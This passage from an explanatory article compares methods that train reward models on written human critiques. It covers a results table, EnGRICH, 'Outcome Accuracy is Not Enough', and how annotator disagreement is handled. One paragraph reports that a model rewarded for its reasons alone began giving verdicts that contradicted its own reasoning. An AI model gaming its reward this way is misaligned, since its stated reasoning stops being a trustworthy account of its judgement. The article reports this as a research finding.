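| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3 14B | Average of two benchmarks | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| | Qwen3 30B | Average of two benchmarks | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| *EnGRICH* | Qwen3 4B | Average of seven benchmarks | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | Average of seven benchmarks | 67.4% | 70.3% |

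The gains are consistent, but not every method produces them. Li and colleagues also tested two earlier ways of using critiques, including the one in the first row. With Qwen3 4B, these averaged 65.9% and 66.3%, about the same as training on choices alone, and with Gemma they did slightly worse. The method that averaged 65.9% had a fifth of the data, because it could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, while the model trained on choices had 60,000 pairs. EnGRICH also used a stronger AI model to turn the human critiques into lists of key points, so not all of its gain comes from what people wrote.

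The benefit carried over to chatbots. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a chatbot trained with the critique-based reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one whose reward model had learned only from choices.

In all these methods, a critique receives no reward unless its verdict matches the human choice. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tried rewarding reasons alone, but the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so the paper added the human choice back to the reward. Critiques can therefore help a reward model predict which response an annotator will choose, but they can't override that choice, even when the annotator's written reason supports the other response.

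The matching also penalises some good judgements. In the first two papers, a model gets less reward for leading with a real fault that the annotator didn't mention, because the fault counts as an unmatched point. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* split critiques into separate points, it kept concrete evidence and filtered out generic subjective statements, which could easily include a complaint that a reply feels cold.

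### When evaluators disagree

Critiques could be most useful where evaluators split evenly. Suppose half prefer the accurate answer A and half the warm answer C. Clicks alone would give A and C equal rewards, whatever the reason for the split. If A's supporters write that C is inaccurate and C's supporters write that A is cold, they disagree about what matters, and the developer could ask each user which they want. If one side writes that the dose in C is wrong and the other that it is right, the developer should check the dose.

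Choice blindness is a bigger problem when critiques are used to learn about values than when they are used to find faults. A complaint about a wrong dose is useful if it is true, but when someone says they chose C for its warmth, the developer learns about that person's values only if warmth was the real reason. The developer could check this by changing C's tone but not its facts and seeing whether the person's choice changes.

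The datasets behind these results contain few such disagreements. HelpSteer3 drops a pair if its three closest ratings are more than two points apart. For a separate test on creative writing, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* collected judgements on 350 examples and removed those on which annotators disagreed, leaving 207.
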